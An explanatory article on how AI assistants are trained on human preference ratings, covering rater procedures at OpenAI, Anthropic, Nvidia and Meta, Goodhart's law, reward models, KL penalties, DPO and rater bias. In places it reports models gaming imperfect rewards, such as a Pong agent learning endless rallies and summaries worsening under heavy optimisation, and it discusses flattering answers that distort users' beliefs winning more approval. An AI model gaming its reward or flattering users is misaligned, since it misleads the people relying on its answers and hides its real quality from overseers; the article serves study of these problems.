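# Training AI assistants on human ratings, and whether the ratings track quality

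## What preference ratings are and what they are supposed to measure

A preference rating is a person's judgement of how good an AI assistant's answer is, given either as a choice between answers or as a score on a scale. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people, called raters, to read and compare answers. They also collect ratings from users, who occasionally leave a thumbs-up or pick one of two replies. Companies can train on both kinds of judgement, so an assistant's style and some of its content depend on what people approved of in earlier versions.

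Training on preference ratings relies on the assumption that people approve of better answers, which is often true. Approval is much easier to collect than proof of quality, but training for approval improves quality only to the extent that the two are correlated.

### From web text to assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. During pretraining, its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, mostly from the web, until it predicts well. The resulting model has learned a lot but is poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida,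 an executive order on faith-based organizations and a convention on plant breeders' rights. It rambles because it has only been trained to continue text, mostly from web pages, which ramble in the same way.

Next, developers fine-tune the model on thousands or millions of questions, each paired with a good reply that a person or another model wrote. The task is still to predict the next word, but the text is now always a request followed by a helpful response, and the model learns that pattern.

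Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make answers with high rewards more likely. The reward applies to the whole answer, whereas fine-tuning works word by word. It can also mark an answer as bad, which a set of good examples cannot do. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A training run needs far more rewards than anyone could afford to pay people for, so developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from a set of human ratings to predict how people would rate a new answer.

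Tülu 3 405B, an Allen Institute for AI model that has gone through all of this training, responds to Lambert's phrase about 2006 with two sentences stating that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

### Why anyone asks for ratings

Reinforcement learning had its first big successes on tasks that a program could score, such as Atari games. Nobody has a formula for how clearly an answer explains a mortgage or how tactful a condolence letter is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues described the same difficulty with much simpler tasks, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. They warned that if an engineer writes a simple formula anyway, the robot will often satisfy it without doing what anyone wanted. Their solution relied on people's ability to recognise behaviour that they can neither specify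 nor perform. Lambert gives a similar reason for the success of ratings on text: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Ratings also replaced formulas that were worse, and any criticism of ratings has to take that into account. Researchers used to score machine-written summaries with formulas such as ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with raters' choices. ROUGE agreed with the raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated examples, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on ratings.

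In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They used 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, to train a simulated robot to do backflips. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only from examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general requests and introduced InstructGPT. Raters preferred even its smallest version to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and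 said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

### One signal among several

Developers no longer rely on ratings alone. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as "just one piece of post-training", the training that comes after pretraining. The fastest-growing piece is reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a person, checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs correctly. Developers also generate training data from written specifications or "constitutions", which set out how an assistant should behave, and use AI models to make some of the comparisons that raters once made. For some recent models, including Kimi K3 (nine specialists) and DeepSeek V4 (more than ten), developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one at the end.

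Still, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of Claude conversations, describes human feedback as central to post-training. It is hard for outsiders to tell how central, because, according to Lambert, nobody has published the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models.

One reason to expect ratings to last is that software can't easily mark much of what people ask for. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort a sample of requests from OpenAI's customers, about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were classification and question answering, which software can mark fairly easily. Those figures are from 2022, and the mix has surely changed now that so much coding work goes to AI. But a program that can verify a proof still can't judge whether advice about a quarrel with a sister is good.

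### Rating, satisfaction, quality and outcome

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much medicine to give a feverish toddler. The medicine comes in two strengths, and the parent says they have the stronger one. The assistant replies warmly and confidently, tells the parent they are doing everything right, and gives the volume for the weaker one, so the dose is about twice what it should be.

A rating is a recorded judgement. A rater might prefer this warm reply to a curt one that tells the parent to read the label and ring a pharmacist, or the parent might tap the thumbs-up. In either case, only the click enters the data. The rater's click is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not the correct one, only the better of those on offer, and every answer on the screen may be wrong.

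The parent's satisfaction is relief, and a click is only weak evidence of it, because a relieved parent may put the phone down without clicking anything. The rater's choice reflects some mixture of personal taste, a guess at what the parent would want, and the job's instructions, since the rater has no sick child and no relief to express. Ouyang and colleagues write that the preferences behind InstructGPT reflected the instructions they gave raters, the fact that the work was paid, and who was paying for it.

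Quality is how good the answer is by a standard other than the rating. Here the standard is a dosing table, and the reply fails it no matter how relieved the parent feels. Quality includes correctness, safety and completeness. A kind tone is arguably also a merit in a reply to a frightened person, but it does not make up for the wrong dose. For other requests, such as a birthday poem, it is hard to name any standard apart from people's judgement, so the rating and the quality may be nearly the same.

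The outcome is what happens to the child, which depends only partly on the answer. A wrong answer may do no harm, because the parent notices that the label gives a different dose or because the child takes one oversized dose and is fine. A child can also be harmed after a perfect answer if someone misreads the measuring spoon. Raters see none of this. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

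InstructGPT's results show that higher ratings sometimes come with higher quality and sometimes don't. On tasks where the answer should stick to a text the user has supplied, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so training on ratings improved accuracy as well as approval. But with the smallest InstructGPT model, approval rose while truthfulness fell slightly. Raters preferred its answers to those of the much larger GPT-3, yet it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers to questions that invite false ones. This is weak evidence, because the difference was small and the larger InstructGPT models improved on the test.

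### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Ratings are a proxy for quality and, less directly, for outcomes, while the reward model is a proxy for the ratings. Almost all measurement of complicated things relies on proxies. They usually work well enough, but problems start when someone optimizes heavily for them.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates Goodhart's law with a story from colonial Hanoi. The French administration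 paid a bounty for rat tails, reasonably assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they would breed more rats with tails.

That is only one way for a proxy to fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and some should worry anyone who trains on ratings much more than others.

The mildest they call regressional. Anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Write a rating as R = Q + N, where Q is quality and N is everything else that moves the rating, from charm to the rater's mood. If Q and N are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, then among answers with rating r

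average quality = r × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(N)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal spreads, answers that score ten points above the average are on average five points better. That is a disappointment, but they are better, and picking still higher scores keeps paying. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to beat, since ordinary statistics can correct for the expected let-down.

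Extremal failure is worse. It occurs when selection reaches cases where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did before. *Embedded Agency* stresses that a proxy may look sound under weak optimisation and then break without warning under strong optimisation. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar with the game Pong. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of good play, and the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

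In the causal form, intervening on the measure breaks its link to the goal. Careful answers may tend to be well organised, so headings and lists are correlated with quality. If a developer then trains for headings and lists, careless answers will have them too. The adversarial form needs a second party with its own aims, like the rat catchers. A mild example would be a rater who is paid per task and clicks without reading.

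Training on a proxy, such as ratings, is not certain to fail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing further on the proxy becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often the two differ enormously. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They find that when huge values of both are very rare, the dependence does not change the nature of the effect. When huge discrepancies are more common, they construct a case of over-optimisation, in which the proxy keeps rising while the goal stalls or falls.

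Good average accuracy is therefore not enough for ratings. Many small errors may do little damage, but a few badly wrong answers that raters love, like the warm reply with the double dose, can do a lot, because optimisation concentrates on whatever scores highest. In one experiment, Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against a reward model improved summaries but heavy training made them worse.

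### What has to be true for ratings to work

Whether ratings track quality depends on whether raters judge as users would, whether raters or users can tell a good answer from a bad one, and whether a person's satisfaction with an answer predicts how things turn out for that person.

Ratings may not reflect what users want. The InstructGPT raters had not written the requests they judged and did not know where the answers would appear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters could misread what the writer intended. Many of the requests came from businesses building products on OpenAI's models, and a business's interests can differ from those of its users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

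Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project produced summaries that its raters thought were good but its researchers thought were fairly poor. They responded by giving raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). So effort can reduce the mismatch, at least for a short summary that a rater can check against the original post. A drug dose is harder to judge because the rater has to know the right figure or look it up.

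Users usually give a thumbs-up within moments of reading a response, before they have acted on it or seen the outcome. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data capture such short-term preferences. They also found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than conversations in general.

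## How companies collect ratings from paid raters

A company that pays for ratings chooses the requests, the raters and the guidelines, and decides which ratings to discard. Much of what looks like human preference in the finished data therefore results from the company's choices.

### One rating from start to finish

The chip maker Nvidia publishes sets of ratings under the name HelpSteer, with enough detail to trace how a single rating was collected. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with requests that people had typed into ChatGPT and shared. They sampled across topics and levels of difficulty and removed anything that looked unsafe, so the data contain little about how an assistant should handle a dangerous request. Two different models from a pool of 17 then answered each request.

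A contractor (Scale AI, for the English requests) sent the request and both answers to three to five raters, who worked independently. Nvidia let them search the web to check facts but forbade them to use language models. Each rater picked one of seven options and wrote a sentence or two of explanation. Six options ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero because Nvidia wanted to stop raters from staying neutral. The seventh option rejected both answers.

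Nvidia then checked the ratings against one another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier set of ratings, gives the example of four raters who answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The researchers keep the three ratings closest together (−1, 2 and 3) but discard the pair because these span four points, and the limit is two. They also leave a pair out of training if the average of the three closest ratings rounds to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. In the 2024 data, these rules and a few others reduced about 10,000 requests to 7,118 usable pairs and raised measured agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The high agreement reported for such datasets therefore describes only the ratings left after filtering.

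### What raters record

The simplest rating to collect is a choice between two answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built its early data from such choices. The instructions to raters include a request for help introducing a new dog to a cat, along with several bad replies. In these, the assistant asks for a fuller description of the pets, invents a website, invents a statistic about pet owners, or claims to have a son who is good with animals. A choice between two of these replies would look the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones. Anthropic therefore told raters to click near the middle of the preference scale when both replies had serious problems. It dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

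Nvidia keeps the strength of each preference and defines the levels. "Slightly better" is for answers that are equally correct and equally obedient to the request, such as two sound accounts of photosynthesis, one with better formatting and more facts. "Much better" fits a case where one answer is right and the other wrong, or where only one follows the instructions. In Nvidia's example, the request is for a list marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One answer does this, while the other uses capitals and recommends exercise as a way to increase oxygen emissions. Raters should reject both answers when, for instance, the question is what time it is in Singapore at 1 pm in San Francisco and the answers are 8 pm and 10 pm. (It is early the next morning.)

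Asking raters to rank several answers yields more comparisons from each reading. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers to the same request and had them sort the answers from best to worst. A ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give six and nine give 36. OpenAI encouraged ties between similar answers but dropped them before training. Since Nvidia and Anthropic also leave out ties or near-ties, reward models learn mainly from pairs where people saw a clear difference.

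Raters can also score each answer separately. InstructGPT's raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Nvidia's raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-point scales. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they scored two answers just before choosing between them, so their scores and choices can be compared. The gap between the two helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the preference (0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where the helpfulness scores were equal, so their choices reflected finer differences than the scores did. Raters also chose the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%), either because people favour what they read last or because stronger models happened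 to write more of the second answers.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0 out of 100, one trained on choices and their strength got 92.7, and one trained on scores first and choices afterwards got 93.7. These gaps are small, so scores and choices seem to carry much the same information, but the test was flawed. Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench in 2025, partly because its pairs contained clues to the better answer, such as a different layout for right and wrong answers in mathematics.

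Raters' written reasons didn't help much as training data. A model that learned to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1, while a version that learned to name only the winner scored 90.0 on the same test. The reasons are more useful for finding out what raters attend to, or say they attend to. When Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons, 61% discussed correctness, 6% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour, and only about 0.3% mentioned agreement with the user's stated views. They conclude that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. That may be so, but raters who have read the guidelines also know which reasons look respectable, and they may not know why one answer appealed to them more.

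Rewriting is the most laborious format. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset for which raters wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer, and a separate group then rewrote the answer to address it. Unlike choosing between answers, rewriting can produce one that is better than any the models gave. But in the early rounds, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened the answers by about 120 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 30. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing.

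### OpenAI's procedure and Anthropic's

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they had collected their ratings, and they had gone about it very differently.

OpenAI wanted raters for its InstructGPT project who judged as its researchers did. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text and rank answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored out of seven. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and an average score of six. About 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork passed. Of the 19 who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

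OpenAI's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 requests. Customers had typed about 26,600 of these into a test page on OpenAI's website, where a notice said that the company might train on what they wrote. The raters wrote the rest themselves, because customers had sent the early models few requests phrased as instructions. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons.

OpenAI gave the raters for InstructGPT long, specific guidelines. For example, an answer should not assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" means the American one. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it later told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation.

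At least one instruction to raters may have given a model a habit that nobody wanted. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges so much partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the instruction. Nvidia's guidelines tell raters to prefer better formatting even when the user has not asked for any, and rank it above clarity, so if an assistant trained on those ratings uses a lot of headings and tables, it is partly doing what Nvidia asked for.

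Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. They held conversations with a model about anything they liked, instead of reading other people's requests. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a second task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

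They chose raters for their writing, again not for agreement. They looked at their 20 or so most productive workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. These workers and others from Upwork formed a regular group of about 30. That group and a larger, less regular pool produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

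Researchers usually check raters' work by mixing in items they have already judged themselves and seeing whether the raters give the same answers. This did not suit the open conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, since no two were alike and the models changed almost weekly. They tried having raters review one another's choices, but reviewers agreed less often with raters who raised difficult topics, so judging raters by agreement would have marked down some of the best work.

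Anthropic limited the raters' freedom with instructions, which said that lying isn't helpful and warned raters to distrust statistics and web links. In one example, the instructions call a reply terrible for quoting a fare of $317 from Dallas to Atlanta, because the assistant could not know the price. Staff also discussed hard cases with the regular raters in a group chat. Raters still often preferred replies with broken links, although clicking the links would have shown the problem.

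Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, less often than OpenAI's raters agreed with one another. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI's ratings were better, because the two companies used different models and requests, and OpenAI had picked its raters partly for agreement.

### Specialists, pay and effort

A team of 30 or 40 generalists can't judge responses in subjects as varied as code, chemistry and Korean. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia's contractors recruited more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions to judge about 40,000 pairs of responses. Slightly more than half of the pairs went to specialists, who needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English.

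Wang and colleagues argue that specialists are worth the money, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire them despite having the strongest models. This shows only that the companies believe specialists are worth it. A proper test would have specialists and generalists rate the same answers, then compare both sets of ratings with a verified solution.

The contractor may affect the ratings as well. Scale AI's raters mostly gave decisive ratings, while ratings from Translated, which handled the multilingual requests, clustered around "slightly better". The firms may have trained their raters differently, or the multilingual requests may have been easier, so that the answers were closer in quality. Wang and colleagues could not tell which. If the raters' training caused the difference, "much better" means different things at the two firms, but a reward model trained on both sets of ratings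 will treat them as equal.

Pay affects how people work. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fee per task, but Anthropic could easily pay Upwork workers by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay, but the workers on piece rates were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, and raised its rates when a slower model made the task take longer. In OpenAI's survey, 17 of the 19 respondents said their pay was fair. The survey was anonymous, which makes it easier to answer candidly, but more than half of the team did not answer it.

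A rater in a hurry could also ask a chatbot which answer is better, and the data would then record a model's preference as a human's. Nvidia has a particular reason to worry about this, because Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4, when used as a judge, favours its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Nvidia therefore banned raters from using language models, though the ban doesn't show how many raters obeyed it.

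### Rating for engagement at Meta

The InstructGPT and Anthropic procedures are four years old. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent account from Meta, whose users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes how Meta improved the models behind these characters over 15 versions. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat with the characters and how much, so it asked raters comparing replies to pick the more engaging one.

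Meta's raters work in two ways. In static annotation, they read a finished conversation, often between a real user and a character, and judge the last reply. In interactive annotation, they talk to the character themselves and judge each reply as it comes. Static annotation covers what users really say, but the rater is judging a reply to someone else. Interactive raters know what they meant by their own messages, but they are talking to the character because it is their job.

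Raters compare replies, rewrite poor ones, and answer questions about common failures, such as whether the character refused a reasonable request or used a stock phrase. In a separate task, they mildly challenge the character to see whether it stays true to its description. If neither of the model's two replies fits the description, the rater writes one that does.

Before training, Meta filters the pairs by features such as differences in length and number of emoji. Otherwise, the reward model might learn to favor length and emoji, which are easier to pick up on than wit or warmth. Nie and colleagues also track whether particular habits, such as saying "I feel like", appear more often in winning replies than in losing ones. The filter keeps a shortcut from dominating the data, but it doesn't change the raters' taste. It almost certainly also removes some pairs in which the longer reply won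 because it was better.

Meta still trains mainly on raters' preferences. It uses users' own reactions only as a supplement, because Nie and colleagues found them noisy even after heavy filtering.

### What raters are for

Most guidelines don't specify whether a rater should choose the answer that the company would want, the one that is right, or the one that the public would want. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) analyses the published procedures and distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because of whom they represent, so their decisions count whether or not the designers agree. Each role requires different raters and a different way of interpreting their disagreements.

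| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Error, which the designers can correct |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is probably wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Information about how opinion divides |
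| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | A conflict to settle fairly, for instance by a vote |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers and said it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. Anthropic's procedure counts as evidence, because it relied on raters' independent judgement. Neither fits its category completely. OpenAI also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which only makes sense if raters know something the researchers don't. Anthropic's group chat mixed staff opinions into judgements that were supposed to be independent.

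Coyne argues that vague instructions make this worse. OpenAI's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and one rater might apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess about public opinion. The data would then mix all three. This may explain some of the disagreement between raters, as Coyne suggests, but the argument is based on the published procedures, and interviews with raters would test it better.

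Authority is the hardest role to take seriously for raters, because they work for the company and it sets the questions. Coyne replies, correctly in principle, that institutions sometimes give authority over themselves to people they employ, as when a government sets up an independent agency. But Coyne also holds that raters have authority only if they are a representative group and the designers neither select them for agreement nor overrule them. None of the procedures described above comes close to meeting these conditions. A company that presented its raters as the voice of the public while picking and correcting them would be shifting blame for the assistant's behaviour onto people with no real say in it.

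Under this scheme, Nvidia's filtering makes sense when raters are reporting facts, because a rater who disagrees with the rest has probably made a mistake. But when the question is one of taste, that rater may represent a large minority of users, whose preferences the filter removes before training begins. Meta's question about which reply is more engaging is also a matter of taste, so by Coyne's reasoning its raters should resemble the people who use the characters.

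Coyne recommends splitting a rating into parts and finding suitable raters for each. For the parent with the feverish toddler, a pharmacist would check the dose and a broad sample of parents would judge the tone. The company would decide whether an assistant should give doses for small children at all, or leave that decision to a representative panel if it is willing to be bound by the panel's answer.

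## How ratings become a reward and change the assistant

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the assistant writes. Raters mostly choose between two answers, and they judge only a tiny share of the answers an assistant could give. Developers derive the numbers from these choices using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons.

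### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater chooses answer A. If the scores are equal, raters split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, about 73% choose it, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88% do. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101 and 100 describe the same preference as scores of 1 and 0. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same request.

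A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers feed it pairs of answers and adjust it to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower. The pairs it ranks wrongly therefore change it most. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the ratings only once, to avoid fitting the model too closely to those pairs.

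The loss doesn't depend on why a rater chose an answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Raters might care most about accuracy, about sending the user to a doctor, or about calming the user down, and each priority favours a different reply. The data contain only the choices, so the reward model has to fit a single score to all of them.

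### Three ways to use the ratings

The simplest method, best-of-N selection, leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant writes N answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Lambert says the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computing power on each answer, often use related techniques. Developers can also fine-tune the assistant on the highest-scoring answers, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more per request.

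Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the assistant. If it goes too far, the assistant may repeat itself, switch languages or fill its answers with special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = r(answer) − λ × log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)).

p_start and p_new are the probabilities of the answer before and during training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely gets a penalty of 2.3λ. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Most RLHF projects in 2026 still use this penalty, according to Lambert. Limiting drift from the starting model may also protect older skills. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld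 and colleagues in which drift strongly predicted how much a model forgot about earlier tasks.

It is possible to work out which model would do best under this penalty. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_start(answer) × e^(r(answer)/λ).

If two answers are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1, the ideal model with λ = 1 gives the better-scoring answer 73% of the time, which is also the share of raters who prefer it. With λ = 0.1, it gives that answer about 22,000 times as often as the other. Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into something the assistant does almost every time, although real training runs stop short of the ideal.

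Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal model shows that an answer's reward equals λ × log(p_new/p_start), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, because only gaps matter there. Developers can therefore put the assistant's own probabilities into the loss:

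loss = −log σ(λ log(p_new(chosen)/p_start(chosen)) − λ log(p_new(rejected)/p_start(rejected))).

With λ = 1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap is log 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for the chosen answer. But the loss also falls if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor, and Lambert says this often happens.

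DPO usually learns from a fixed collection of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones. Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Developers still use it a lot because it is simple and the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

### Random error and shared bias

Raters make mistakes, but some kinds of mistake do much more damage than others.

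Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1, so 73% of careful raters would choose it. Now suppose that raters click the wrong button, at random, one time in five. The share of recorded choices that go to A is

0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% ≈ 64%.

The gap a reward model would learn shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but A is still ahead. The preferred response also stays ahead in any other pair, because a true preference of p becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, which is above one half whenever p is. Collecting more ratings also helps. With 100 ratings of this pair, A would win a majority more than 99% of the time.

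Now suppose that nobody misclicks, but every rater adds 0.6 to the longer answer just for being longer. (Raters do seem to favour length.) The shorter answer is better by 0.4, so the longer, worse answer comes out ahead by 0.2 and wins σ(0.2), or about 55% of the time. Adding raters makes the error more likely, because the worse answer would win a majority about four times in five with 100 raters and almost always with 1,000. Discarding ratings that disagree with the rest, as Nvidia does, wouldn't help either, because raters who share a bias tend to agree.

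A shared bias of this size changes the winner only when the shorter answer is better by less than 0.6. If the shorter answer were better by 1, it would still win about 60% of the time. But when the bias does change the winner, optimisation amplifies the error. By the formula for the ideal model, if λ = 0.05 and the two answers are equally likely at the start, a 55% preference for the longer answer leads the assistant to give it 98% of the time.

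*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, roughly, if raters' errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned scores put the answers in the right order. That condition fits tired raters who misclick, but not errors that favour a particular kind of answer, such as a long or confident one.

### When groups want different things

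Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's ratings teaches the assistant to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly hurts the students who need the money.

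A Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count if it has enough data and every pair of answers is compared equally often. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, on average.

Suppose there are three possible answers. One leaves the grant out, one includes a paragraph about it, and one covers nothing else. Richer students prefer them in that order. Poorer students like the paragraph best, then the answer that covers only the grant, and like the answer without it least. The average share of comparisons that each answer wins depends on the mix of students:

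| Answer | 60% richer, 40% poorer | 80% richer, 20% poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the grant out | 60% | 80% |
| Includes a paragraph on it | 70% | 60% |
| Covers only the grant | 20% | 10% |

With the 60/40 mix, the reward model ranks the answer with the paragraph first, even though 60% of students prefer the answer without it. That may well be a good compromise, but it depends on the third answer, which always loses to the answer with the paragraph and so raises that answer's average. If the company had compared only the first two answers, the one without the paragraph would have won. The choice of answers to compare can therefore determine which one ranks first.

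With the 80/20 mix, the answer without the grant wins. Suppose a paragraph about the grant loses each richer student 1 unit of benefit and gains each poorer student 20. Including it would bring an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per student, but the reward model would still score the answer without it higher, because people's choices show which answer they prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Some companies ask how strong a preference is, but "much better" could describe both a small annoyance and the loss of a college place. Giving more weight to strong preferences could also let a small group with extreme wishes outvote everyone else.

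The Borda count also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. With the 60/40 mix, richer students could pretend to like the paragraph least, which would lower its average from 70% to 40% and make the answer without the grant win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

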